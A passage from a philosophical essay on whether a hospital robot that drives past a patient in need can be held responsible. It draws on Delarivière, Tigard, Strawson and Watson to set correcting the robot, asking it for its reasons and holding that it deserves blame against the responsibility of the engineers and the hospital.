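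A more practical worry is that developers will escape blame by pointing to the machine. Delarivière answers that one party's responsibility need not reduce another's. If Lee Harvey Oswald had told a friend that he planned to shoot the president, and the friend had given him a gun, the friend would have been responsible for his own part and Oswald would have been no less responsible. Similarly, an engineer who skipped the tests with fallen patients failed in her duty whether or not the robot is also to blame.

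This is right in principle, but a hospital under pressure may still find it convenient to say that the robot made the mistake. Delarivière's own standard offers some protection, because under it we must consider what blaming each party would achieve. Engineers can run more tests, redesign the planner and warn other hospitals, and managers can pay compensation. The robot can do none of these things, so at present the hospital would gain much more by holding people responsible.

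### Correction, answerability and deserved blame

Daniel Tigard's "Artificial Moral Responsibility" (2021) draws on contemporary accounts of responsibility to argue that we can hold machines responsible in some ways but not in others. We can distinguish three things people might do after the robot drives past someone who needs help.

People might correct the robot. Correction is justified if it makes the robot safer at a reasonable cost, and it doesn't require the robot to have anything we would have to call a belief. Engineers correct a thermostat by recalibrating it, and they can correct the robot from the design stance by changing its software.

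People might also treat the robot as answerable, which means asking for its reasons, disputing them and expecting it to change its behaviour in response. This requires much more. The robot's answers must depend on the states that produced its behaviour, or they will only be plausible stories. The points it accepts in the discussion must also affect its later behaviour. Results can still justify starting the practice before anyone is sure that the robot meets these conditions, because asking takes little effort and engineers can compare the answers with the logs. If a nurse explains that a silent patient may be having a stroke, and the robot then starts checking people who sit unusually still, the practice has achieved something an apology alone would not.

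Saying that the robot *deserves* blame means that resentment would be a fitting response to what it did. Good results can't show that resentment is fitting. The hospital can use the responsibility strategy to decide when blame is worth using, and Hage rejects desert altogether. Strawson keeps desert but treats it as part of the reactive attitudes, which are fitting only if the action showed ill will or disregard. The hospital still has to find out why the robot drove on to know whether its action showed either.

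Watson asks what it would mean to call a criminal morally responsible if no retributive attitude towards him were appropriate. Staff could still keep part of the practice with the robot. They could demand its reasons, reject bad ones and expect it to do better, without thinking that it ought to suffer for what it did.
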